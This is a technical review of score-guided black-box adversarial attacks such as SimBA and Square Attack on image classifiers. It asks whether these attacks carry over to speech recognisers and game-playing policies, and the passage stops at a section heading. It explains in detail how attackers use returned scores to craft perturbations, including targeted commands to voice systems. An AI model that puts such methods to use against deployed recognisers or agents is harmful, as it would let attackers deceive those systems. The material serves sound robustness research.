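# Score-guided black-box attacks on speech recognition and reinforcement learning policies

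## Black-box attacks, speech recognisers and learned policies

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model return a wrong answer. An attacker who has a copy of the model can use its internals to find such a change. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not use those internals and often has only the answers that the model returns. Many models return a numerical score with the answer, as in "cat, 87%", and an attacker can use this score as a guide. The attacker makes a small random change to the input and keeps it if the score moves in the desired direction. Researchers developed this method on image classifiers.

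In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) suggested that their score-guided attack, SimBA, should suit any task whose model returns a continuous score. They gave speech recognition and policy networks (networks that choose actions, such as moves in a game) as examples, but left testing them to future work.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays close to the original by some distance measure but changes the model's prediction. Researchers had described such inputs for linear spam filters by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks.

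The perturbation is the difference between the modified input and the original. A model receives images and recordings as lists of numbers, so a perturbation is also a list of numbers. For a picture of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, it might be (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Three measures of a perturbation's size are common in the literature.

- L0 counts the numbers that change: 2.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the two inputs: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
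- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change: 0.4.

A limit on L0 lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount, while a limit on L∞ allows only small changes but lets them cover the whole picture. All three limits are proxies for whether a person would notice the change.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, such as labelling a cat as a dog. A targeted attack must produce a wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand, which is usually harder.

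### What the attacker gets to see

Suppose an online service labels photographs and returns "cat, 87%" for a picture of a cat. An attacker's method depends on what access they have to the service.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute a gradient, which shows, for every pixel, how fast the 87% score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One calculation therefore shows which way to change each pixel.

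An attacker who sees only scores has to alter the input and check how the scores change. Suppose a model gives a picture a score of 0.87 for "cat", the correct label, and 0.08 for "dog". If a slight alteration lowers the "cat" score to 0.866, the alteration has helped. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) measure progress by the gap between the scores of the correct label and its nearest rival, which is 0.79 for the original picture. An untargeted attack succeeds once that gap closes. Real services return similar scores. For a photograph of camera equipment, Google's Cloud Vision service gave Guo and colleagues "Camera Accessory 87%", "Product 82%" and several further labels. Those percentages add up to far more than 100, and the service left out every label below the top few. Such scores can still guide an attack if they change when the input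 changes.

If the service returns only a label such as "cat", most small changes to the image produce the same label, so the attacker learns little from each. Decision-based attacks therefore tend to start with an image that the service already mislabels and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label, as Zheng and colleagues describe.

An attacker can also avoid querying the target by using a transfer attack, which means building the adversarial example on a substitute model and hoping that it works on the target. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses a strict version for speech, in which the attacker has full access to a public recogniser and never accesses the target while preparing the audio. Transfer and query-based attacks overlap somewhat, since some attackers query the target to train the substitute.

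Queries take time and money, so an attack has a query budget, the largest number of queries that the attacker may make. In 2019 Google charged $1.50 per thousand queries, so an attack that used 100,000 queries on one image would have cost $150. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that decision-based attacks often take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, whereas NIST puts recent black-box techniques at typically under 1,000. These counts mean little without the success rate and perturbation size because, as Guo and colleagues point out, an attacker can always save queries by accepting more failures or a larger perturbation.

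### From a waveform to a text

A digital recording is a list of samples, each a measurement of the sound wave at one instant. DeepSpeech, the recogniser Carlini and Wagner attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), takes audio with 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A three-second command is therefore a list of 48,000 numbers, and the attacker changes these numbers.

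The recogniser's first stage cuts the waveform into short frames and computes the energy in each frequency band of each frame. Whisper, the OpenAI model introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses 80 bands and 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds. Because the frames overlap, changing one sample alters two or three of them.

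A neural network then turns the frames into probabilities for tokens, which are characters or pieces of words. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network gives each character and a "blank" a probability at every frame. A path is one choice of character or blank per frame. CTC turns a path into text by merging consecutive repeated characters and then deleting the blanks. With a dash for the blank, the paths CC-A-TT and -C-A-T- both become CAT. A path's probability is the product of its frame probabilities, and a text's probability is the sum over all the paths that reduce to it.

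For example, suppose a clip has two frames, and in each frame the recogniser assigns "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Only one path produces an empty text, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Three paths produce the text "a" (aa, a- and -a, where - is the blank), and their probabilities sum to 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64.

Whisper has an encoder-decoder design instead. The decoder writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the audio and on the tokens already written. The probability of the text is the product:

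P(text | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | token 1, audio) × …

Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of about 0.66. If a perturbation lowers one of them to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the product falls to about 0.36. For long texts these products become tiny, so engineers work with their logarithms. A third design, the transducer, is common in live transcription and, like CTC, sums over alignments between sound and text. In all these designs, the probability of a particular text, or its logarithm, can shift by small amounts. This value is the transcription score, the speech counterpart of the 87%.

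The counterpart is imperfect because a recogniser cannot list a score for every possible text, as an image classifier can for every label. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so the recogniser has to search for a good one, a step known as decoding. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest option at each step. In the toy case it picks two blanks and prints nothing, although "a" is the likelier text. Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidates at each step and does better. Many systems also add a separate language model's score, with a tunable weight, as Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*. An attacker can therefore raise the transcription score of a chosen text for some time before that text appears in the output, if it ever does.

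AutoAttack is a standard bundle of four attacks on image classifiers. According to *TransferBreaker* (2026), two of them do not carry over to speech recognition, because one needs a ranking of class scores and the other needs a decision boundary, and neither is well defined when the output is a sequence.

Researchers measure a recogniser's mistakes by word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "turn the kitchen light off" and the output is "turn the kitchen lights", one substitution and one deletion in five words give a WER of 40%. Insertions can push WER above 100%. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists WERs for good systems from 1.4% on clean audiobooks to 25.5% on dinner-party conversation, so a WER under attack means little without the WER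 on the unaltered audio. Radford and colleagues add that WER counts harmless formatting differences as errors; on several datasets, standardising the text before the comparison cut WER by up to half.

WER suits untargeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner had little interest in these because they thought a misspelt word would not help an attacker much. They counted a targeted attack as successful only if the output matched the chosen phrase exactly.

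For the size of an audio perturbation the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the perturbation)

At an SNR of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the perturbation and ten times its amplitude. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Carlini and Wagner also use decibels, but they compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the original. Their figures are therefore negative, and −31 dB means the perturbation's peak is about one thirty-fifth as high as the original's. Their measure is related to L∞, whereas SNR uses average power and is related to L2. A sharp click and a faint hiss through the whole clip can have the same SNR but very different peaks.

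### Learned policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. At each step it receives an observation of its environment and selects an action. The environment then changes, and the policy may receive a reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over it is the return. In the video game Pong, with +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost, a 21–15 win gives a return of 6. Many methods discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts as 0.73. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to achieve a high expected return.

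*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used policies for four Atari games. An observation was the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1 in total. A network can produce two different kinds of output from such an observation.

Some policy networks output a probability for each action, for instance up 0.70, stay 0.20 and down 0.10, and the policy samples an action from these probabilities. TRPO and A3C, two of the training methods that Huang and colleagues used, produce such networks.

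A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. It might output 3.1 for "up", 2.9 for "stay" and 1.4 for "down". Q-values are in units of reward and have no fixed sum. The policy takes the action with the largest Q-value, so a perturbation that raises the Q-value of "stay" by 0.3 without changing the others switches the choice from "up" to "stay". In the network that outputs probabilities, a small perturbation only changes how often each action is chosen.

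Both kinds of number are action scores, and both vary smoothly enough to guide an attacker, but the chosen action alone does not. Huang and colleagues faced this problem with DQN, where the gradient of the final choice is zero for almost every input. They converted the Q-values into probabilities (the three above become roughly 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09) when computing the attack, and left the policy unchanged.

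An attacker might also watch the return. Unlike an action score, the return is complete only at the end of an episode, and a single wrong action may leave it unchanged.

### Early attacks with gradients

Before the 2019 suggestion, researchers had shown that both kinds of system are vulnerable to an attacker who has the gradients. Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the average return by half or more. The DQN policies were more fragile than the other two kinds. A change of 0.001 disappears when a screen is stored in the usual 8 bits per pixel, so the result is better evidence of how sensitive the networks are than of what an attacker could do to the screen itself.

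Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong phrases for each. Using up to 5,000 gradient steps per clip, they made DeepSpeech transcribe every phrase, at a mean distortion of −31 dB. A refined objective lowered the mean to −38 dB, but those examples reliably fooled only greedy decoding. Silence was an easier target than any phrase, as distortion of less than −45 dB was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing.

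The single-step method that had worked on images and Atari screens could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first along the direction of the first gradient, then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the non-linearity of the audio preprocessing and the recurrent network. Slight random noise stopped their basic adversarial examples from working, though examples with a perturbation about 10 dB louder could withstand it. None of the examples in the paper survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

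Neither Carlini and Wagner nor Huang and colleagues used the scores a model returns to queries to guide an attack. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they expected black-box versions of their attack to follow. Huang and colleagues ran black-box tests, but these were transfer attacks, which used perturbations computed on a separately trained policy for the same game. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target, but in most games they still lowered the return substantially, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms.

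## How random steps and a score find an adversarial input

Besides a model that returns scores, SimBA needs a step size ε and a set of directions. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the input, and a step adds ε times that list to the input. The simplest directions have a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so a step makes one colour of one pixel slightly brighter or darker. Guo and colleagues require the set to be orthonormal, which means every direction has length 1 and any two are perpendicular.

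For a picture with the correct label "cat", an untargeted attack runs as follows.

1. Query the model with the original picture and record the score for "cat".
2. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
3. Add εq to the current picture and query the model. If the "cat" score is below the recorded one, keep the change and record the new score.
4. If it is not, subtract εq from the current picture instead and query again. Keep this change if it lowers the score, and otherwise discard q.
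5. Stop when "cat" is no longer the top label or the query budget is spent. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose the score starts at 0.87 and the attacker wants to lower it. Adding the first direction gives 0.866, so the attacker keeps it after one query. Adding the second gives 0.869, which is worse, but subtracting it gives 0.861, so the attacker keeps the subtraction after two queries. Adding the third gives 0.863 and subtracting it gives 0.862. Both are higher than 0.861, so the attacker drops that direction. After five queries, the attacker has taken two steps and lowered the score by 0.009.

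If the first sign works half the time, a direction takes 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, depending on the data and the model. A targeted attack uses the same loop but keeps the changes that raise the score of the chosen label.

### The size of the perturbation

After T directions, the perturbation δ is a sum α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_Tq_T, in which each α is ε, −ε or, for a discarded direction, 0. Squaring the length of this sum produces one term α² for each direction and one cross term for each pair of directions. The cross terms are all zero because the directions are perpendicular. Therefore

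‖δ‖² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² ≤ Tε², and so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε√T.

The two sides are equal when every direction yields a step. With ε = 0.2, for example, 400 accepted steps give a perturbation of length 4, whichever directions they used. The attacker never reuses a direction because a repeated one could cancel an earlier step, which wastes queries, or add to it, which makes the perturbation longer. Taking all 400 steps along the same direction would give a length of 80.

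Under this bound, halving ε allows four times as many steps within the same L2 length, but those steps need about four times as many queries. The bound limits only the perturbation's L2 length. With single-pixel directions and ε = 0.2, each altered value moves by 51 of the 255 brightness levels, which is a large L∞ change even if the L2 length is small.

### Why one of the two signs usually works

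Let g be the gradient of the score at the current picture. A very small step of size ε in direction q changes the score by about ε(g·q), where g·q is the slope of the score along q. Reversing the step reverses the change, so either the step or its reverse lowers the score unless the slope is exactly zero.

Over a longer step the slope itself can change. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance, which is a limit on the curvature of the score f. Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*, use this assumption to analyse a closely related method. With the better of the two signs, it gives

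new score ≤ f(x) − ε|g·q| + Lε²/2.

The middle term is the gain from the slope and the last is the most that curvature can take back. The gain is larger whenever

ε < 2|g·q| / L.

If the slope is 0.02 and L is 0.1, a step of 0.2 lowers the score by at least 0.004 − 0.002 = 0.002, and any step below 0.4 is certain to lower it. If the slope is only 0.005, the limit falls to 0.1, and a step of 0.2 may fail to lower the score in either direction. A step longer than the limit may still lower the score.

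The method analysed by Bergou and colleagues tries each random step with both signs, then moves to whichever of the two new points and the current point scores best. SimBA accepts the first improvement, which saves queries but sometimes misses a larger gain from the opposite step. Bergou and colleagues prove that the number of queries their method needs to reach a point with a small gradient grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The best bound they cite for deterministic methods, which may have to test every direction before moving, grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The proof shows how the search scales but does not guarantee a successful attack, because the model may still label a point with a small gradient correctly.

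The choice of directions also matters under this condition, because directions with steeper slopes tolerate larger steps. Besides single pixels, Guo and colleagues tried smooth wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, and kept only the lowest frequencies. They plotted how random steps changed the score that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. At least one sign, plus or minus, lowered the score for 98% of the low-frequency directions and 73% of the pixel directions. The average drop was almost proportional to ε and grew faster for the low frequencies. The percentages come from a plot for a single photograph, although Guo and colleagues write that the pattern was consistent across images.

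### A worked example with a linear score

A linear score makes it possible to calculate how much an attacker loses by not having the gradient. Suppose that g is the same everywhere and that its d entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. One sign then always works, and each step lowers the score by ε|g·q|. The average size of a Gaussian draw, ignoring its sign, is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. After T steps the expected drop is therefore

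Tεσ√(2/π).

The perturbation now has length ε√T. An attacker who knew the gradient would spend this whole length on a single step straight down the slope. The drop would be the length of the step times the length of g, which is close to σ√d when d is large, so it would be about ε√T × σ√d. Dividing the first drop by the second gives the share that random steps achieve:

√(2T / (πd)).

Bergou and colleagues derive the same factor per step, √(2/(πd)), for the mirror case of a fixed gradient and a random Gaussian direction.

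Five seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second is a list of d = 80,000 numbers. The attacker needs T = 0.01 × π × 80,000 / 2, or about 1,260 steps, to achieve a tenth of the gradient attacker's drop. This takes about 1,900 queries at 1.5 queries per step. Half of the drop would take about 31,400 steps and 47,000 queries. After all 80,000 directions, the attacker achieves only 80% of the drop, because it has moved equally far along every direction, while a gradient step moves further along the steep ones.

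Random steps compare better with a gradient step if the attacker can use a longer perturbation, because the drop in score grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while the perturbation's length grows only with √T. About 354 random steps of size ε lower the score as much as one gradient step of the same size, but the resulting perturbation is 19 times as long.

### What the linear assumption leaves out

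Real scores don't change linearly with the input, so along some directions neither a step forward nor a step back improves the score, and the attack uses two queries without making progress. Probabilities also flatten near 0 and 1. In a two-label classifier that computes its probability from an internal value called a logit, lowering the logit by 1 takes a probability of 0.5 down to 0.27, but takes 0.999 only to 0.997. An attack on a very confident model therefore changes the score only slightly at first.

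Real gradients are not Gaussian either. The low-frequency results suggest that, for images, some directions matter much more than others. If one eighth of the directions held the entire gradient and the attacker knew which eighth, the attack in the example above would need an eighth as many steps.

The example also assumes that every score is exact. If the same input can get slightly different scores, the attacker may keep a bad step or reject a good one, and a misleadingly low recorded score can block good steps later. *Stochastic Optimization with Random Search* (2025) studies a variant that compares only the two trial points with each other, on the same data sample, so it doesn't rely on a noisy value for the current point.

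Finally, the label changes only when another label scores higher than "cat", and lowering the score for "cat" does not favour any particular alternative. The perturbation can therefore move towards one wrong label and then another, a waste that Tariolle and Yger (2026) call "class drift" in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. They ran SimBA for a few iterations, picked the wrong label with the highest score at that point, and raised its score from then on. On ResNet-50, with 100 pictures and a budget of 10,000 iterations, this increased SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70%. Targeting a randomly chosen wrong label instead reduced the rate to 14%, so the benefit came from picking a label that was already close.

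### SimBA on images in 2019

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They set ε to 0.2 and tried at most 10,000 directions per photograph in untargeted attacks and 30,000 in targeted ones. In the untargeted attacks, single-pixel steps succeeded on 98.6% of the photographs and averaged 1,665 queries, while low-frequency steps succeeded on 97.8% and averaged 1,283. The medians were much lower, at 944 and 582, because a minority of hard photographs pulled the averages up. Bandits-TD, the strongest earlier score-based attack in the comparison, succeeded on 80.5% and averaged 5,251 queries.

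The average perturbation for single-pixel steps had an L2 length of 3.98. At ε = 0.2, a perturbation of that length takes about 400 accepted steps, while a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 possible directions. In the linear example, 400 steps in that many dimensions would produce only 4% of the drop from a gradient step of the same length. The steps were still enough to change the label, which fits Guo and colleagues' intuition that the exact direction hardly matters if the boundary between two labels is close.

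Targeted attacks took about five to seven times as many queries as untargeted ones, averaging 7,899 with pixels and 8,824 with low frequencies. The low-frequency version had a lower median, 4,854 queries against 7,038, but it succeeded on 96.5% of the photographs, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. Restricting the search to low frequencies can speed it up but can also exclude a perturbation that would work. The restriction gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, where targeted attacks took 322 queries with pixels and 353 with low frequencies.

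Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned only its top labels. They tried to lower the highest score among the original top three labels, and counted an attack as successful when all three had disappeared. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 images with 5,000 calls per image, which cost $7.50 per image at the time. A decision-based attack succeeded on 25% with the same number of calls. The sample was small and the service may have changed in the years since, but the test showed that SimBA could work without a full list of probabilities.

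### Other ways to use the same score

*On the Almost Sure Convergence of the Stochastic Three Points Algorithm* (2025) divides gradient-free optimisation methods into direct search, which tries steps and keeps those that improve the objective, and gradient estimation, which approximates the gradient from function values. SimBA and its best-known successor are direct search methods.

Andriushchenko and colleagues published Square Attack in 2020. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) describes how it works under an L∞ limit of ε. The attacker first covers the picture with stripes, then repeatedly picks a square patch at a random position. Within the patch, the attacker shifts each of the three colour channels by either +ε or −ε from the original picture, which gives eight possible combinations, and keeps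 the change if the score improves. Each trial takes one query. The perturbation uses the full permitted change from the beginning, whereas SimBA's grows one step at a time.

Square Attack's patches start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the patch area halves at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. By default, the attack measures the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels, which avoids class drift. When Tariolle and Yger replaced this measure with one based only on the correct label's score, the success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 98.7% to 85.0% with a budget of 15,000 queries.

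The attack's efficiency depends on these hand-made choices. Yatsura and colleagues trained a small network to choose the size and colour of the patches during the attack, and it improved on the standard schedules by up to 20%, depending on the model and the budget.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate perturbations instead of one. In each generation, the attacker queries the model with every candidate and selects parents, favoring those with better scores. The attacker then combines parts of two parents into each new candidate and adds small random changes. GenAttack (2019) used this method against image classifiers, scoring candidates by the class probabilities. The search can follow several routes at once and doesn't require gradients or a smooth score, but each generation requires one query per new candidate.

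Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, show why following several search paths might help. They ran a simple one-pixel-at-a-time search on the same pictures with many random seeds, and the seeds led to different successful perturbations of varying quality. The score therefore has many local optima where a single search can settle. They then compared a genetic algorithm with six other population methods, using 500 candidates for up to 500 generations, or up to 250,000 queries per run.

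On CIFAR-10, the genetic algorithm had the study's highest success rate, 97.4%, but only when each pixel value could change by up to 0.2 and the penalty on perturbation size was suitable. With the same penalty and a limit of 0.1 it reached 61%, and with a limit of 0.01 it reached 2.6%. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Zarzecki and Arabas used default settings and did not include SimBA or Square Attack, so their results rank the population methods but do not show that a population beats a single random search.

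The most direct way to estimate the gradient is with finite differences. The attacker raises one input value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h to get the slope for that value. Repeating this for every value gives the whole gradient. This takes two queries per value, so the five-second recording needs 160,000 queries before the attacker makes the first change to it. ZOO, an attack from 2017, estimates slopes this way, one value at a time.

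Natural evolution strategies (NES) use random directions that change all the values at once. For n random directions u and a small distance h, the estimate is

g ≈ (1/n) × sum of [(f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) / 2h] × u.

The attacker weights each direction by how sharply the score changes along it, moves against the estimated gradient, and repeats the procedure from the new point. Zarzecki and Arabas report that NES needs a hundredth to a thousandth of the queries that pixel-by-pixel differences need. Searching a smaller space also saves queries. They report that AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO, needs 93% fewer queries because it searches a compressed version of the perturbation.

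In the linear example, estimation does slightly better than SimBA. Measuring the slope along n perpendicular random directions and then moving along the combined estimate gives √(n/d) of the ideal drop. Reaching a tenth of the ideal drop takes 800 directions, or 1,600 queries at two per direction, compared with about 1,900 for SimBA. Estimation needs fewer queries because it uses the size of each change in the score, while SimBA uses only the sign.

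The order was reversed when Guo and colleagues compared attacks on real image models in 2019. The NES-based attack needed 28,174 queries on average and succeeded on 85.4% of the photographs. One likely reason is that an estimator uses a whole batch of queries before each move, and its estimate soon goes out of date on a curved score, while random search can benefit from every query. Guo and colleagues also ran the NES-based attack with its default settings, which may not have suited it.

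### Query efficiency on images in 2025 and 2026

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran the most useful recent comparison of SimBA and its successors, in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. They tested SimBA, Square Attack and their own method, RIBA, on the same models under the same limits: up to 10,000 queries per picture, and an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Inception-v3 and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring regions, while ViT-B/16 is a transformer. Each cell of the table gives the success rate, then the average and median number of queries for the successful attacks.

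| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.8%; 233; 116 | 84.8%; 1,567; 1,021 | 80.4%; 1,154; 690 |
| Square Attack | 100%; 147; 67 | 99.6%; 221; 31 | 99.9%; 204; 102 |
| RIBA | 100%; 107; 50 | 99.2%; 239; 66 | 100%; 311; 79 |

On the two ImageNet models, Square Attack succeeded more often than SimBA and needed about a sixth or a seventh as many queries on average. The true gap is wider because the averages omit the pictures on which SimBA failed. Square Attack dates from 2020, so most of the improvement in this comparison came within about a year of SimBA. The newest method does not consistently beat Square Attack. The medians also support the claim in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) that powerful score-based attacks can succeed with only dozens of queries.

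RIBA saves queries by learning from earlier ones. For each picture, it trains a small network to predict the attacker's objective for any perturbation, and uses the predictions to improve its next proposal, updating it 120 times between queries. Its advantage showed on hard pictures. For the hardest 5% on Inception-v3, it took 2,069 queries on average, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack. Training on the logarithm of the probabilities, which magnifies small changes, cut its average on CIFAR-10 from 579 queries to 107. Using the logarithm would make no difference to SimBA with exact scores, because whatever lowers a probability also lowers its logarithm.

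Much of Square Attack's speed comes from assumptions about images and image models. Krone and colleagues attribute its very low median query count on Inception-v3 to the initial stripes, which suit convolutional networks. The median on the transformer was three times as high.

SimBA's reported success rate varies widely with the test. In 2019, Guo and colleagues reported 98.6% success on ResNet-50 in a test that had no L∞ limit and let a single pixel value change by 0.2. In 2026, Tariolle and Yger found 43% success on a network of the same design when every change was capped at 8/255.

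An attacker who also has a substitute model can do better. Zheng and colleagues tested 29 query-based attacks. Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator, but the best score-based attack overall was MCG, which combines queries with information from substitute models. MCG's efficiency depends on having a suitable substitute.

Recent work also tests much smaller query budgets. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes comparisons at 360 and 720 queries per image, and applies SimBA and Square Attack to the compressed representation inside an image generator instead of to the pixels. *GSBA^K* (2025) introduces another score-based attack and reports that the attack's advantage over an earlier method shrank at small budgets, because having few queries limits every black-box attack.

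These low counts apply to ordinary models. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, lowers the success rate of all the attacks. On two ImageNet models trained this way, Tariolle and Yger found success rates of 22–28% for SimBA and 56–70% for Square Attack. On the larger model, attacks on most pictures either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed after using the whole budget, so a more efficient search could have gained little. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, Krone and colleagues similarly found that RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 pictures, the same rate as a standard white-box attack that took up to 10,000 steps with the true gradient.

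## What must hold before the method carries over to another task

Guo and colleagues made their suggestion about speech recognition and policy networks on the ground that SimBA is conceptually suitable for "any task for which the target model returns a continuous score for the prediction". Together with the paper's introduction, the suggestion amounts to this argument:

1. Almost every input has an adversarial example close to it.
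2. An attack is therefore a search of the small region around the input, and a random search needs only a continuous score to guide it.
3. Speech recognisers and policy networks have a continuous score.
4. A random search may therefore work on them too.

Guo and colleagues relied on two theoretical papers for the claim that adversarial examples are almost always close by, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018). They argued that both systems have a suitable score because each is trained to maximise one, the probability of the correct transcription for a speech recogniser and a reward for a policy network.

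A score-guided attack needs a number that the deployed model returns for each input, and this number may differ from what training maximises. For an image classifier the two are the same, because training raises the probability of the correct label and many services return that probability. A speech recogniser also computes probabilities, but the service around it may return only the text. The difference is greater for a reinforcement learning policy, because its network outputs action scores, while the reward comes from the environment after the policy has acted. A Q-value does estimate future reward, but a perturbed observation can lower the estimate without reducing the reward the policy earns in the game.

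An attacker can fix the argument by replacing the training objectives with transcription scores and action scores, but the argument still depends on five conditions.

### The attacker sees the score

If a voice assistant returns only text, an attacker using SimBA has no scores to compare and cannot take the first step.

Hiding the score does not make a model safe, because decision-based attacks need only the predicted label, but it does make an attack take more queries. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, three label-only attacks averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries per photograph, against 1,665 for SimBA with single-pixel steps, and their perturbations were also larger. Two of the three averages came from other researchers' papers, so the ratios are rough.

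The scores a service returns may also be enough for one attack goal but not for another. Suppose it returns "turn the kitchen light off" with a confidence of 0.94. An attacker who wants any wrong transcript can try to lower that number, but one who wants "unlock the front door" needs the probability of that phrase, which the service does not return.

### The score responds to small changes

A continuous function can still be flat in places, and a search gets no guidance there. Shafahi and colleagues list local flatness among the reasons an attack may fail in practice even though adversarial examples exist.

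Rounding produces the same effect. Suppose the true score is 0.874 and the service returns two decimals, so the attacker sees 0.87. A step that lowers the score by 0.001 gives 0.873, which also appears as 0.87. SimBA discards this step and every other step with an effect of that size.

The attacker can respond with longer steps. If the score is close to linear, a step ten times as long lowers it by 0.01, and the attacker sees 0.86. But this step is 10ε long, whereas ten small steps in perpendicular directions would have achieved the same drop with a total perturbation of length √10 × ε, or about 3.2ε. Rounding therefore makes this attacker's perturbation about three times as long.

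The score must also be reported in a form that shows progress while the target is still unlikely. A target phrase of 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻¹², which a service that rounds to two decimals would return as 0.00. If the attacker raises the probability of every token to 0.3, the service still returns 0.00, and the score doesn't change until the tokens average about 0.64. A service that returned natural logarithms would show the increase from 0.1 to 0.3 as a rise from −27.6 to −14.4.

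### A better score brings the attacker closer to the goal

A score can fall while the answer stays the same. For example, a perturbation might lower a policy's Q-values from 3.1, 2.9 and 1.4 to 2.6, 2.4 and 0.9. The chosen action's Q-value has dropped by 0.5, but the policy still chooses that action because the other Q-values have dropped by the same amount.

Tracking the gap between the two highest scores solves this problem for an image classifier and for a single decision by a policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value.

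In speech recognition, an attacker cannot compute such a gap without a full list of transcripts. The probability of the correct text can also fall because some of it has shifted to the same words with a comma, which would not help the attacker. With a policy, the attacker can close the gap and change the action without lowering the return. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way for one step may do no harm if the ball is at the far end of the screen. An attacker who uses scores against a policy therefore needs some further reason to think that the wrong action will do damage.

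### The same input can be tried again

SimBA compares two versions of the same input at a time, holding everything else constant. An attacker with a saved recording can submit as many versions as the query budget allows. But live speech ends when the speaker finishes, and a policy acts on each observation before the game moves on. If a game requires 15 decisions a second, each observation is current for about 67 milliseconds, and a 1,000-query attack within that time would need 15,000 answers a second.

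An attacker may be able to avoid this limit by saving the observation and querying the policy outside the game, or by restarting a simulator from a saved state. The attacker could also search for one perturbation that works on many inputs and spread the queries across them, but a change in the score between queries may then come from the input instead of the perturbation.

Repeating the input is also not enough if the model has a memory. A policy that uses earlier observations can give the same screen different scores at different moments. To check, an attacker can send an unaltered input twice. If the two scores differ by 0.006 and a typical step changes the score by 0.004, a single comparison cannot show whether a step helped.

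### The search fits the query budget

In the linear example, an attacker with 1,000 queries can try about 667 directions at 1.5 queries per direction. This achieves about 7% of the drop from a gradient step of the same length on five seconds of audio (80,000 numbers), about 12% on an Atari observation (28,224), and about 5% on an ImageNet photograph (150,528). SimBA worked on the photographs, so the number of input values alone is no reason to expect failure on speech or games.

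The example doesn't account for how close the wrong answer is, which varies a great deal. Guo and colleagues needed only 36 queries for one photograph, but more than 10,000 for some photographs on Inception-v3. The total for a whole attack also depends on the number of inputs. An attacker who makes 1,000 queries for every observation in a 1,000-step episode needs a million in all.

### What convergence theory adds

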